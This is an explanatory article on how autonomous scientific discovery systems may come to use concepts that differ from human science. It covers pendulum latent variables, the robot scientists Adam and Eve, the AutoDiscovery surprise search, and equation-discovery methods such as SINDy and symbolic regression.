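# Overseeing autonomous discovery systems whose concepts drift from human science

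## What it means for a machine's concepts to drift from human science

An autonomous discovery system is a machine that carries out several steps of research, from hypothesis to interpretation, with little human intervention. Such systems now propose hypotheses, run experiments and fit laws to the results, but nothing forces them to use the same quantities as scientists. Their quantities can differ even when they study something as simple as a pendulum.

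Physicists usually describe a swinging pendulum by two numbers: the angle of the arm and its angular velocity, which is how fast the angle changes. They could use the arm's potential and kinetic energy instead, an alternative that Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, give to show that the choice is not unique. (Strictly, the energies need a supplement. Potential energy is the same on the left as on the right, and kinetic energy is the same in both directions of swing, so the pair leaves open which side the arm is on and which way it is moving.)

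A machine may arrive at neither pair. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, trained a neural network on pendulum videos without giving it any physics. The network compressed the images into two numbers. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for a written formula that fits data, to link the first number, z₀, to the angle θ, and found a close fit:

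$$z_0 = -0.26 - 0.74\sin\theta + \sin(2\theta - 0.9)\,\bigl[0.27 - 0.15\sin(\theta + 1.48)\bigr]$$

At an angle of zero, z₀ is about −0.35. It is −0.80 after a quarter turn one way and 0.70 after a quarter turn the other way. Textbooks have no name for this quantity, but z₀ and the variable paired with it contain enough information for the network to predict the next moment of the video.

### Variables, concepts and drift

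A variable is any quantity that can take different values. A system's state variables are a set of quantities just large enough to predict how the system will evolve. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a video camera filming a pendulum. At 128 by 128 pixels and three colors, the camera records 49,152 numbers per frame. This is far more than a pendulum's state requires, yet a single frame is still not enough to predict the motion because it doesn't show how fast the arm is moving. The arm's angle and angular velocity are enough.

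A model is anything that predicts some variables from the values of others, whether a one-line equation or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. A concept is a distinction that a science or a machine draws reliably and uses, such as the one between hot and cold or acid and base. The condition about use matters for machines because a network's internal states can be grouped in an enormous number of ways, most of them arbitrary, as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They count a grouping as a representation only if it tracks some regularity across contexts and plays a part in what the network computes.

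Conceptual drift is a growing mismatch between the concepts a discovery system uses and those of human science. If the system introduces a single unfamiliar variable, people only have to translate it into terms they know. The mismatch grows when the system runs in a closed loop, using each experiment's result to choose the next test without a person involved. A hypothesis in the tenth cycle may then depend on a variable from the ninth that nobody ever translated.

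Machine-learning researchers use the similar phrase "concept drift" for something else. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines a concept as the joint probability P(X, y) of the inputs X and the label y. Drift occurs when that probability differs between two times, so that Pₜ(X, y) ≠ Pₜ₊w(X, y). For example, a fraud detector faces concept drift when thieves change their tactics and today's payments no longer resemble its training data. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, but this does not fix conceptual drift, which can arise even when the data never change, as when the description of the pendulum changed but its physics did not.

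### Three kinds of departure

A finding can depart from human science by using unfamiliar variables, by combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, or by having no readable statement.

The pendulum formula is readable, but it describes a non-standard variable, meaning a quantity that a machine uses to state a finding and that has no accepted counterpart in the science concerned. Anyone with school trigonometry can compute z₀, but a physicist has no reason to care about that particular mixture of sines. This problem is milder for pendulums than it would be at a research frontier. Zhang and colleagues could write z₀ in terms of the angle only because physicists already used the angle as a variable. They also ran their system on videos of a fire, where it estimated that there were about eight variables, but they had no standard human variables to translate these into.

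Other findings use only ideas that every specialist knows, in combinations that no specialist would be likely to propose. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to look for these. The researchers broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas, which allow 3,353,896 trios. One score measured how plausibly three ideas would sit together in a paper, and another measured their availability, meaning how well placed any community of existing authors was to propose them. The search favored trios that were plausible but unavailable to every community. To test the scores, the researchers built them from work before 2025 and looked for combinations that first appeared in 2025 papers. Selecting less than 1% of the candidates recovered these at 35.9 times the rate of chance. For strictly novel combinations, the figure was 3.24 times,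 even with extra weight on unavailability.

A specialist can follow such an idea once someone has written it down. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls a machine a "cultural alien" if its hypotheses are unfamiliar but understandable, and contrasts it with a "cognitive" alien intelligence, whose predictions no human scientist could understand or represent.

That second possibility includes models that work without any readable statement of what they have found. The older pendulum system of Chen and colleagues is a small example. Its variables supported accurate predictions, but Zhang and colleagues found no formula connecting them to angle and angular velocity. Advanced Science News' *Artificial physicist to unravel the laws of nature* (2022) reported that, with a double pendulum, some of the variables loosely matched the angles of the arms and the rest matched nothing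 the team tried. A readable statement may still exist, because Zhang and colleagues searched only formulas built from sines, sums, differences and products, with some trials of other elementary functions.

No one yet knows whether any machine concepts are permanently untranslatable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes machine concepts that people could learn with effort or a good explanation from "alien concepts", which nobody could effectively put into human terms. According to the paper, research on the insides of neural networks relies on the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to what a model does.

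Pierucci and colleagues give a counting argument for taking the possibility seriously. All finite descriptions, in words, formulas or code, can go on one endless numbered list. There are too many ways of dividing an infinite set of internal states into two groups to fit on such a list, so some divisions must lack a description. A real network has a finite number of states, so each division can be described, but N states allow 2^N divisions and most would need impractically long descriptions. The argument is sound, but it would apply equally to a thermostat with a continuous dial. It establishes little about trained models, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, because it counts possible distinctions, not the ones a network uses.

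A proof could also, in principle, use standard terms throughout and still be too long for anyone to absorb. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read, and focuses on the second kind, whose cases and interconnections would take more than a human lifetime to absorb. OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow, published in September 2026, so far belongs to the first kind. A computer has checked it, but as far as anyone knows, no person has gone through it in full.

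### Opacity and legibility

In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a model from the legibility of its findings, and is worried about the second. A model is opaque when people cannot follow its workings, even if they can inspect every part. Legibility is the degree to which people can understand and use a finding.

Opacity and conceptual drift can occur separately. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting protein structures, is opaque. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) notes that systems of this kind often predict accurately without the explicit theories that science has traditionally favored. But each of AlphaFold 2's predictions is an arrangement of atoms in space, which a biologist can work with much like any other structure. In the pendulum formula, by contrast, every term is visible, but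 a physicist still has to ask what z₀ is.

Better tools for looking inside models would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers might locate a distinction in a network, measure when it is active and establish what changes when they alter it, yet still be unable to state what it distinguishes. They present this as a possibility rather than a catalog of known cases, and they propose a program for finding instances.

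Legibility is a matter of degree, and human science has never been fully legible. Carter gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Researchers do know the long chain of herbal medicine, chemistry, animal studies and clinical trials that led to the drug, whereas a machine's discovery might come without a chain that anyone can follow.

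### Checking, interpreting and steering

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a research setting in which the scientist's role shrinks largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

Checking means finding out whether a result is true. It fails when a false result passes every test people thought to run, and someone then bases a treatment or a machine on it. Interpreting means working out what the result amounts to in terms people can use. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) frames the challenge as expressing results in a vocabulary that scientists can recognize, understand and value. When interpreting fails, a true result goes unused, or people apply it where it does not hold. Steering means deciding what the system looks for. It would fail if a search spent months on a question nobody wanted answered because nobody could tell what the system was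 looking for.

These tasks require different degrees of understanding, and checking may require the least. In Claire Malone's *AI's black box problem* (2026), the physicist David Sutherland says that reproducibility matters more than interpretability. Another physicist, Admir Greljo, argues that people could verify the answers of a fully autonomous system by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) observes that chess players trust an engine's move because the engine wins, not because they understand the move. But chess has fixed rules and every game ends in an undisputed result, whereas few scientific claims can be tested so often with such clear results.

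*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) is more concerned about checking, because models that predict without explaining are harder to falsify and their limits are harder to map. It argues that even if accuracy were secured by other means, people would need explanations to give feedback and direct the research. This seems right, particularly for directing research. A person can always ask for a result, such as a lighter alloy, and let the machine work out how to achieve it, but cannot ask for more experiments on a quantity that has no name and no known meaning. The paper also acknowledges that machines might make discoveries in new kinds of mathematics that they can share with one another but cannot explain to people, in which case insisting on human understanding might only slow progress.

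### How far drift goes, and what it can bring

Concepts can drift from human ones to different degrees within a single model. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tested a chess network for six concepts that human players use. The researchers tried to detect each concept from the network's internal activity at each layer. Their detectors were right 70–85% of the time in layers 2 to 5, but only 50–65% of the time by layer 15. Guessing between two equally common answers would be right 50% of the time. The network seems to start with concepts close to human ones and move away from them in later layers, though a simple detector can also miss a concept that the network still represents in a more complex form.

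Today's laboratory systems have had less opportunity to drift from human concepts. King points out that they usually build their experiments from a small set of actions that people defined in advance, such as choosing which compounds to test or setting the temperature.

Some drift is a welcome part of discovery. Human science has also advanced by changing its variables. Chen and colleagues note that the laws of thermodynamics could not be worked out until people had formalized temperature, pressure, energy and entropy. *Concept frustration* (2026) studies what happens when the human list of concepts lacks one that is closely related to those already on it. The machine's internal arrangement of the known concepts then conflicts with the human one. When the researchers added the missing concept, the model's representation of the known concepts reorganized and the two arrangements became consistent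 again. A mismatch can therefore point to something that human science has left out, although the researchers caution that real-world cases may be more complex.

It can also point to a fault. King warns that a robot can repeat a systematic error with exceptional precision, and a shared software defect can produce the same false result in several laboratories. Suppose a system constructs a new variable that predicts the yield of a chemical reaction, but nobody can say what it measures. The variable may reflect a property of the ingredients that chemists have overlooked, or a temperature sensor slowly going out of calibration. The two could look the same in data from that one laboratory. Running the reaction on different equipment would help tell them apart.

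## How closed-loop discovery systems work and where human concepts enter

A closed-loop discovery system starts from background knowledge, forms a hypothesis, chooses an experiment, carries it out, analyzes the data and revises its beliefs, which become part of the background knowledge for the next round. People can supply the vocabulary at every step, as the designers of the first such systems did.

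The best-documented closed-loop discovery systems come from Ross King's group, now at Cambridge and Chalmers University of Technology. The group put Adam into service at the end of 2005 to study the genes of baker's yeast. King describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs.

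### The loop, step by step

Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) but not which genes encoded them. Adam's task was to find those genes. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, it started with a logical model of yeast metabolism, a public database of genes and reactions, and standard software for finding similar genetic sequences. People had also written its ontology, an explicit list of the kinds of thing in a field and the relations between them. According to King, a scientist "can discover only what its language enables it to represent."

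**Hypothesis.** Adam used abduction, or reasoning from a fact to something that would explain it. If yeast carries out a reaction, some gene must encode the enzyme responsible, and a yeast gene that resembles a known gene for that enzyme in another species is a good candidate. Every hypothesis linked a gene from the list of yeast genes to an enzyme from the standard classification. Adam could therefore propose pairings that no biologist had thought of, but not new kinds of things. To do that, a system would need to be able to define its own terms. Programmers have tried to build this ability since the 1970s, and King regards the problem as unsolved.

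**Choice of experiment.** The robot scientist Adam selected experiments that would discriminate between its competing hypotheses. If one hypothesis gives a 90% chance that a yeast strain will grow slowly and a rival gives 10%, slow growth multiplies the odds in favor of the first by nine. If both give 90%, slow growth leaves the odds unchanged. People supply the possible experiments, but the system may develop its own way of ranking them. Eve, a later robot scientist, relied less on explicit hypotheses and more on a statistical model, learned from earlier results, of which compounds were worth testing. Such a model need not group compounds as a chemist would. Eve's main finding was still easy to state. *Genesis* (2024) reports that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites.

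**Execution.** Adam's equipment included three incubators, three robotic arms and a freezer. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports a capacity of about 1,000 new experiments and more than 200,000 observations a day. This step leaves the least room for new categories because people decided what each instrument would measure.

During analysis, the system turns raw readings into evidence. When people choose how to summarize the readings, such as by the area under a growth curve, they know what the summary means. But if a neural network compresses the readings into whatever numbers predict best, the system starts to use variables that no person defined.

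**Revised belief.** Adam adjusted the probabilities of its hypotheses, but the hypotheses themselves stayed in human terms. King points out that the true explanation is often missing from a scientist's list of candidates, in which case the least bad candidate can end up with a high probability. A system with a fixed human vocabulary can make this mistake because it has no way to express the right answer. A system that carries new variables forward might avoid it, but its concepts could also drift from human ones.

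### What the 2026 Chalmers study found

In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) connected Eve to language models and automated reasoning. They began with a database of roughly 60,000 facts about yeast, such as which strains tolerate which chemicals. They then used a program that learns general rules from facts written in logic, and it extracted 735 patterns. Regression linked these patterns to measured levels of amino acids, which gave 1,933 hypotheses. One was that extra arginine would help yeast withstand lithium.

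The system used a language model, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, only after this point. One agent explained the hypothesis and drafted plans for testing it, another chose the best plan, and a third turned it into machine-readable instructions. The robots grew yeast for 20 hours with and without a stressful chemical and a nutrient supplement. They also tested a control nutrient that the regression predicted would have no effect. A mass spectrometer measured whether the supplement had built up inside the cells.

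The researchers report on nine hypotheses:

| Supplement and source of stress | Predicted effect on stressed yeast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Harm | Harm |
| Glutamate, spermine | Harm | Harm, but no buildup of glutamate in the cells |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Help | Opposite direction to the hypothesis; the control had a larger effect |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Help | Harm, and the control did as much |
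| Lysine, sucrose | Harm | Help |
| Arginine, lithium | Help | Little effect |
| Proline, lactic acid | Help | Little effect |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Help | Partial help |
| Proline, formic acid | Harm | No harm, according to data already collected |

(For glutamate and formic acid, the study's summary of results lists a predicted benefit. Its text states the reverse, a prediction of harm followed by a measured benefit of 9.5% per millimolar of glutamate. The prediction failed on either reading.)

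The researchers count the arginine–caffeine and aminoadipate hypotheses as confirmed and the glutamate–spermine one as partly confirmed. Only the arginine–caffeine prediction was correct in every respect. Aminoadipate helped the yeast as predicted, but its measured level inside the cells changed in the opposite direction from the prediction, so the reason for the effect is uncertain.

The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the system's second pass through the loop. After the prediction about glutamate and formic acid failed, a regression related cell growth to the levels of many chemicals in the cells. The weighted mixture of those levels could have served as a non-standard variable, but the next hypothesis used a single named chemical, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. This kept the finding legible but may have made it less accurate. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that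 models of how chemicals flow through the cell might have avoided some of the failures, but could produce hypotheses that are harder to interpret.

People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally carried plates between machines, moved files between computers that were not networked, and reviewed each plan for safety. According to the study, the system needed no intellectual input from people beyond a definition of its scope and limits. This omits an important contribution by the researchers, who made the only extension to the system's vocabulary. The existing ontology of yeast traits could be used to compare a mutant with a normal strain, but not to express a statement such as "cells with less arginine resist caffeine better." The researchers added the categories that made such statements possible.

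The system is closest to level 3 on King's 0-to-5 scale of autonomy. At that level, a machine runs the loop within a question and a set of experiments that people have defined. Only level 5 includes creating new concepts. King says in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) that people remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and providing ethical oversight.

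### Surprise as a rule for what to pursue

The Chalmers system ranked hypotheses by the weights from its regression. A system with no assigned question needs another rule. *AutoDiscovery* describes a system of the same name that looks for results that change a language model's beliefs the most. The system works on existing datasets and runs no physical experiments. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) developed it at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit.

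The measure is called Bayesian surprise. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, from the belief before the evidence (the prior) to the belief after it (the posterior). For a single yes-or-no claim whose probability moves from p to q, it is

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If a belief moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the surprise is 0.9 log₂(1.8) + 0.1 log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. A move from 0.9 to 0.95 yields only about 0.02 bits, because the evidence mostly confirms what the observer already expected.

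AutoDiscovery uses a slightly richer version. It asks the language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, then shows it the results and asks again. The numbers of "true" and "false" answers define a curve over possible degrees of belief, and the surprise is the divergence between the curves before and after the model sees the results. A result counts only if the average belief reaches or crosses 0.5. Because the second curve pools both rounds of answers, a firm belief is hard to overturn. If nine of ten answers were "true" at first, at most one of the next ten can be "true" for the result to count.

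The search builds a tree in which each hypothesis leads to follow-up hypotheses. It returns to branches that have produced surprises while still trying less explored ones. The reward depends only on whether a belief has crossed 0.5, so a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 gets the same reward as one from 0.05 to 0.95.

AutoDiscovery measures surprise against the language model's prior, which Agarwal and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. They avoided human ratings of interest because scientists often disagree about what is interesting. In tests on 21 datasets, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more results that were surprising under this prior than other search methods. Human experts in the field also found 67% of these results surprising. The rule gives no reward for a result that would surprise an expert but was already likely under the prior.

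The choice of prior could cause drift. If a system took its prior from its own earlier findings, its expectations and its choice of what to study would gradually diverge from those of scientists. This could happen even if it wrote every hypothesis in plain English.

Surprise is also a poor guide to importance, as Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* acknowledges. University of Washington students tried AutoDiscovery on ten projects in spring 2026. One group found a correlation suggesting that tests of a battery's health may speed up its aging, but confirming this would need a controlled experiment. Another group gave the system 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor designs. About half of the resulting hypotheses were illogical, and none was worth pursuing. The students blamed the mismatch between simulated numbers and expectations based on real measurements.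 With data from real reactor experiments, the system produced about 15 possible leads.

### Anthropic's enzyme system and the dispute over who discovered it

On September 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a biological finding by agents running on its language model, Claude. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an enzyme system associated with an array of repeated DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic calls the discovery autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

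According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme, not a new sequence, and Anthropic says nobody had described this pattern before. One agent spotted the repeats "by eye," according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). The enzyme system's function is still unknown.

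By October the announcement had become a public controversy (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). One biologist objected in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Critics also pointed to earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggeration. MIT Technology Review sees a broader disagreement behind the dispute, with AI companies presenting their systems as discoverers and others seeing a discovery as the joint product of many people and tools. The magazine grants that narrowing down the candidates was useful but asks for a clearer standard of what counts as a discovery.

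Much of the dispute comes from using one word for several steps of the loop. The agents searched the data and identified the pattern, while people chose the research program and tested the agents' reports in the laboratory. Nobody has yet worked out what the enzyme system does, and it was working out the function that made CRISPR important. The case does not show conceptual drift, because all the terms in the finding, such as "enzyme" and "repeat," are standard biology.

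### Why drift is likelier in learned representations than in prose

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it usually states hypotheses in words with established meanings. The format of the task often reinforces this. AutoDiscovery states each hypothesis as a sentence about how variables are related in a given context, and a program must be able to test it on a dataset whose variables people chose. A language model can coin a term, and King notes that such models can propose definitions for unnamed concepts, but a reader then at least has a definition to examine.

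King explains that a neural network trained to predict measurements transforms its inputs, such as pixels or a list of atoms, into an internal representation that makes the prediction easier. Ordinary training adjusts this representation to reduce error and does not penalize it for departing from human categories. A concept may be spread over many numbers in the representation, each of which may also contribute to many other concepts.

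Many discovery systems combine the two. A language model might use a network of this kind as a tool and then report that a certain compound should bind tightly to a protein. The report would use ordinary chemical terms and omit the learned variables behind the prediction, so a supervisor who read only the reports would see no drift. The language model's own internal states are also learned, so it could write in conventional terms while relying on unconventional concepts.

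### Are current agents built for autonomous science?

The pull toward familiar language may slow drift, but it may also limit discovery. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues made this case in May 2026 in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They accept that agents are useful collaborators and that autonomy is more feasible in mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds. Their argument is about the natural sciences, where checking is slow and results need interpretation.

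People still choose the problem, though AI tends to push them toward whatever is easy to measure. In an analysis of 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%. The published papers from which the models learn also arguably leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical skill of laboratory work.

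Training on human preferences may also pull models toward consensus. To look for signs of this, Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models to propose new hypotheses based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. On a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning, answers to the materials papers had an average similarity of 0.64 between models from different providers, compared with 0.72 between repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from ten models contained an effective 3.6 distinct ideas, compared with 2.9 when all ten came from one model. These results show that the models converge, but not that preference training is the cause.

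Finally, they argue that agents handle evidence badly and that physical results rarely flow back into the models behind the predictions. They cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) gives some indication of why. Most of the 50 or more systems it reviewed were strong in only two or three of six research stages, which run from reading the literature to producing a paper and do not include revising beliefs as a separate stage.

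Bisht and colleagues doubt that scale will solve these problems. They cite a finding that the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the software around it. This is good evidence against relying on better surrounding software, but it also suggests that a better model could help a great deal.

The Chalmers study contradicts Bisht and colleagues' claim that current agentic systems have no mechanism for feeding physical results back. A failed prediction led to the aminoadipate experiment, and stored data from that experiment gave the researchers reason to put the ninth hypothesis aside. However, the feedback came through regression and a structured database, not the language model. That fits the remedy Bisht and colleagues propose, an explicit record of beliefs that persists and changes throughout an investigation.

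The evidence is mixed on whether scientific consensus limits what these systems discover. AutoDiscovery rewards results that overturn the model's expectations, though the same model also proposes the hypotheses. Anthropic's agents noticed a pattern that the company says was not in the literature. In mathematics, King describes how an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using an unexpected link to algebraic number theory. A model trained on existing literature can evidently depart from received opinion, at least where errors can be detected quickly. In the natural sciences, slow and ambiguous checking therefore looks like a more serious obstacle than consensus alone.

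Their point about the choice of problem holds up best. People chose the organism and the kind of experiment for Eve, the datasets for AutoDiscovery and the research program for Claude. People also set the direction of research at Berkeley's A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, according to Sisson (2026) in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to remain central to framing problems even as machines take over more of the exploration and execution.

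## How machines find equations in variables people have chosen

Most programs that discover equations start from a table. Each column holds a quantity that someone decided to measure, such as a planet's distance from the sun, and the program searches for a formula that connects the columns. The formula is therefore written in familiar quantities, which leaves little room for conceptual drift. But people also decide which formulas the program may consider, which limits what it can find.

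### From BACON to Schmidt and Lipson

In the late 1970s, Pat Langley of Carnegie Mellon University wrote BACON, which he went on to develop with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon and others. BACON applied a few rules of thumb to columns of numbers. When two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio. When one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. When a column came out constant, it reported a law. Three idealized planets are enough to show the method:

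| Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. The ratio D/P falls as distance rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. That product rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two and gets D³/P², which is constant. The cube of a planet's distance is therefore proportional to the square of its period, which is Kepler's third law.

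The search is short because the first two columns are the right ones. Somebody had to work out the distances from the planets' positions in the sky and think of comparing them with the periods. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, revive an old objection that such programs succeed because people have organized the data in hindsight. One of their examples is STAHLp, a program from the same tradition that worked out the role of oxygen from two statements about mercury, one of which listed a gas as an ingredient of a compound. In the early 1770s, chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could enter into chemical combinations, and changing that view was part of Lavoisier's achievement.

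In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, published a system that searched a far larger space of formulas. (Lipson later co-wrote the pendulum study that produced z₀.) They tracked the motion of springs and pendulums, and their program looked for combinations of the measured quantities that stayed constant over time. Many useless formulas also stay constant, so a candidate had to predict how the quantities change relative to one another as well. The program recovered expressions for energy, among other laws, with no physics built in, although people had chosen which quantities to track.

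### Sparse regression

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, call Schmidt and Lipson's work a breakthrough but object that the search takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large systems. Their alternative, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), replaces the open-ended search with a list of candidate terms and assumes that only a few of them matter.

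The method begins with measurements of a system's state at many moments, arranged in a table X with one row per moment. A second table, dX/dt, holds the rate at which each quantity was changing. Instruments seldom measure these rates directly, so researchers usually estimate them from successive readings, which amplifies noise. The next step is to build the library Θ(X), a wider table with one column for every candidate term, such as x, x² or sin x, evaluated at each moment. The program then looks for the coefficients Ξ that satisfy

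$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \Theta(X)\,\Xi$$

Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the total squared error, gives almost every term some small coefficient, because each term can fit a little of the noise. SINDy sets every coefficient below a cutoff λ to zero, fits the remaining terms again, and repeats. The published code does this ten times.

In an example with invented numbers, a weight on a spring has position x and velocity v, and its true law is dv/dt = −4x − 0.2v. The first term is the pull of the spring and the second is friction. The library has six terms and the cutoff is 0.1.

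| Candidate term | First estimate | After dropping and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | dropped |
| x | −3.94 | −4.01 |
| v | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| x² | 0.05 | dropped |
| xv | −0.04 | dropped |
| v² | 0.02 | dropped |

The two remaining terms are the right ones, and their coefficients are closer to the truth than before. A cutoff of 0.3 would also have removed the friction term, leaving a law under which the weight bounces forever. Brunton and colleagues recommend choosing λ by testing on data held back from the fit and by looking for the point where extra terms stop improving accuracy much. The choice of units can also affect which terms are removed. An x² term that belongs in the law and has a coefficient of 0.5 when x is in meters has one of 0.005 when x is in centimeters, and the same cutoff would delete it unless the researchers rescale the columns first.

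The choice of library matters more than the choice of cutoff. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) notes that the choice of terms usually reflects some knowledge of the system, and that polynomials are common because many standard models contain them. For example, suppose a pendulum's true law is dω/dt = −4 sin θ, where θ is the angle and ω is the angular velocity, and the library contains only polynomials up to cubes. For small swings, −4θ + 0.67θ³ is a close approximation. At 3 radians, when the pendulum is almost upside down, the true value is −0.56 but the approximation gives +6, which has the wrong sign and is about ten times too large. Someone would have to think of adding sin θ to the library to fix this.

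*Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) gives a second condition, that the measurements must include the right states. If nobody records the velocity of the weight on the spring, no library of functions of its position will help, just as a single video frame was not enough to predict the pendulum's motion.

When both conditions hold, the method can recover dynamics that took specialists nearly 30 years to work out. Brunton and colleagues did this using data on fluid flowing past an obstacle. But people could recognize the result as correct because they already knew the specialists' answer.

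### Evolutionary search and the price of length

Schmidt and Lipson's approach is symbolic regression by evolutionary search. People supply building blocks, such as the input variables, constants, addition and multiplication, and the program assembles them into formulas, so it needs no list of finished terms. It stores each formula as a tree. The tree for −4x − 0.2v has seven nodes, with a minus sign at the top and two branches below it, one multiplying −4 by x and the other multiplying 0.2 by v.

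The program starts with a population of random trees and scores each one against the data. It then makes altered copies of the better ones. A mutation changes one part of a tree, for instance by replacing v with x or a plus sign with a times sign. A crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another. After many generations, the surviving formulas tend to fit well, but the best formula may not be among them. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, point out that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient in every case. Chance also affects the outcome. When *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used symbolic regression to describe a trained network, it ran 50 separate searches to see which formulas kept turning up.

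A longer formula can always fit the data at least as well, if only by fitting the noise. So the program usually returns a set of formulas instead of one winner. Each is the most accurate found at its length, and together they form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. For the weight on the spring, it might look like this (the numbers are again illustrative):

| Formula for dv/dt | Nodes | Average error |
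|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 |
| −4x | 3 | 0.26 |
| −4x − 0.2v | 7 | 0.050 |
| −4x − 0.2v + 0.01xv | 13 | 0.049 |

A person looking for the place where the curve goes flat would pick the third formula, but an automatic rule may not. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, choose the formula with the largest drop in log error per unit of added length. Here, the step to −4x scores 1.14 per node and the step to the third formula scores 0.41, so the rule selects −4x, which leaves out friction. That formula works well for finding how fast the spring oscillates but is useless for finding when it will stop.

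A preference for short formulas thus relies on the true law being short in the vocabulary people have supplied. Sin θ takes two nodes if sine is among the building blocks, but otherwise it needs a long series of powers of θ. The length of a law can also depend on the choice of variables.

### Distilling a formula from a neural network

Evolutionary search becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Cranmer and colleagues therefore train a neural network and then fit formulas to its parts, a method called symbolic distillation.

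The researchers use a graph neural network, which treats a system as objects joined by links. For each link, one part of the network computes a message, a list of numbers that depends on the two objects. The network adds up the messages reaching each object, and a second part turns the total into a prediction, such as the object's acceleration. For planets, the messages can play the role of forces. During training, a penalty pushes most of the numbers in each message toward zero. The researchers then record each part's inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to find formulas that fit these records. Finally, they replace the parts with these formulas and refit the constants.

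Splitting the problem into parts makes the search far smaller. If each of two parts could be any of a billion formulas, searching for both at once means covering 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for each separately means covering two billion candidates in total. This reduction depends on an inductive bias that people chose, the assumption that objects interact in pairs and that the effects add up.

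Cranmer and colleagues first tried the method on simulated particles whose force laws they knew. For an inverse-square attraction in two dimensions, the true forces explained 99% of the variation in the main message components when the network trained with the penalty, and 0.4% when it trained without one. For electrically charged particles, the figure was only 0.4% even with the penalty, but limiting each message to two numbers raised it to 95%. Even successful messages were mixtures of the horizontal and vertical forces, which the researchers could recognize because they had written the simulation.

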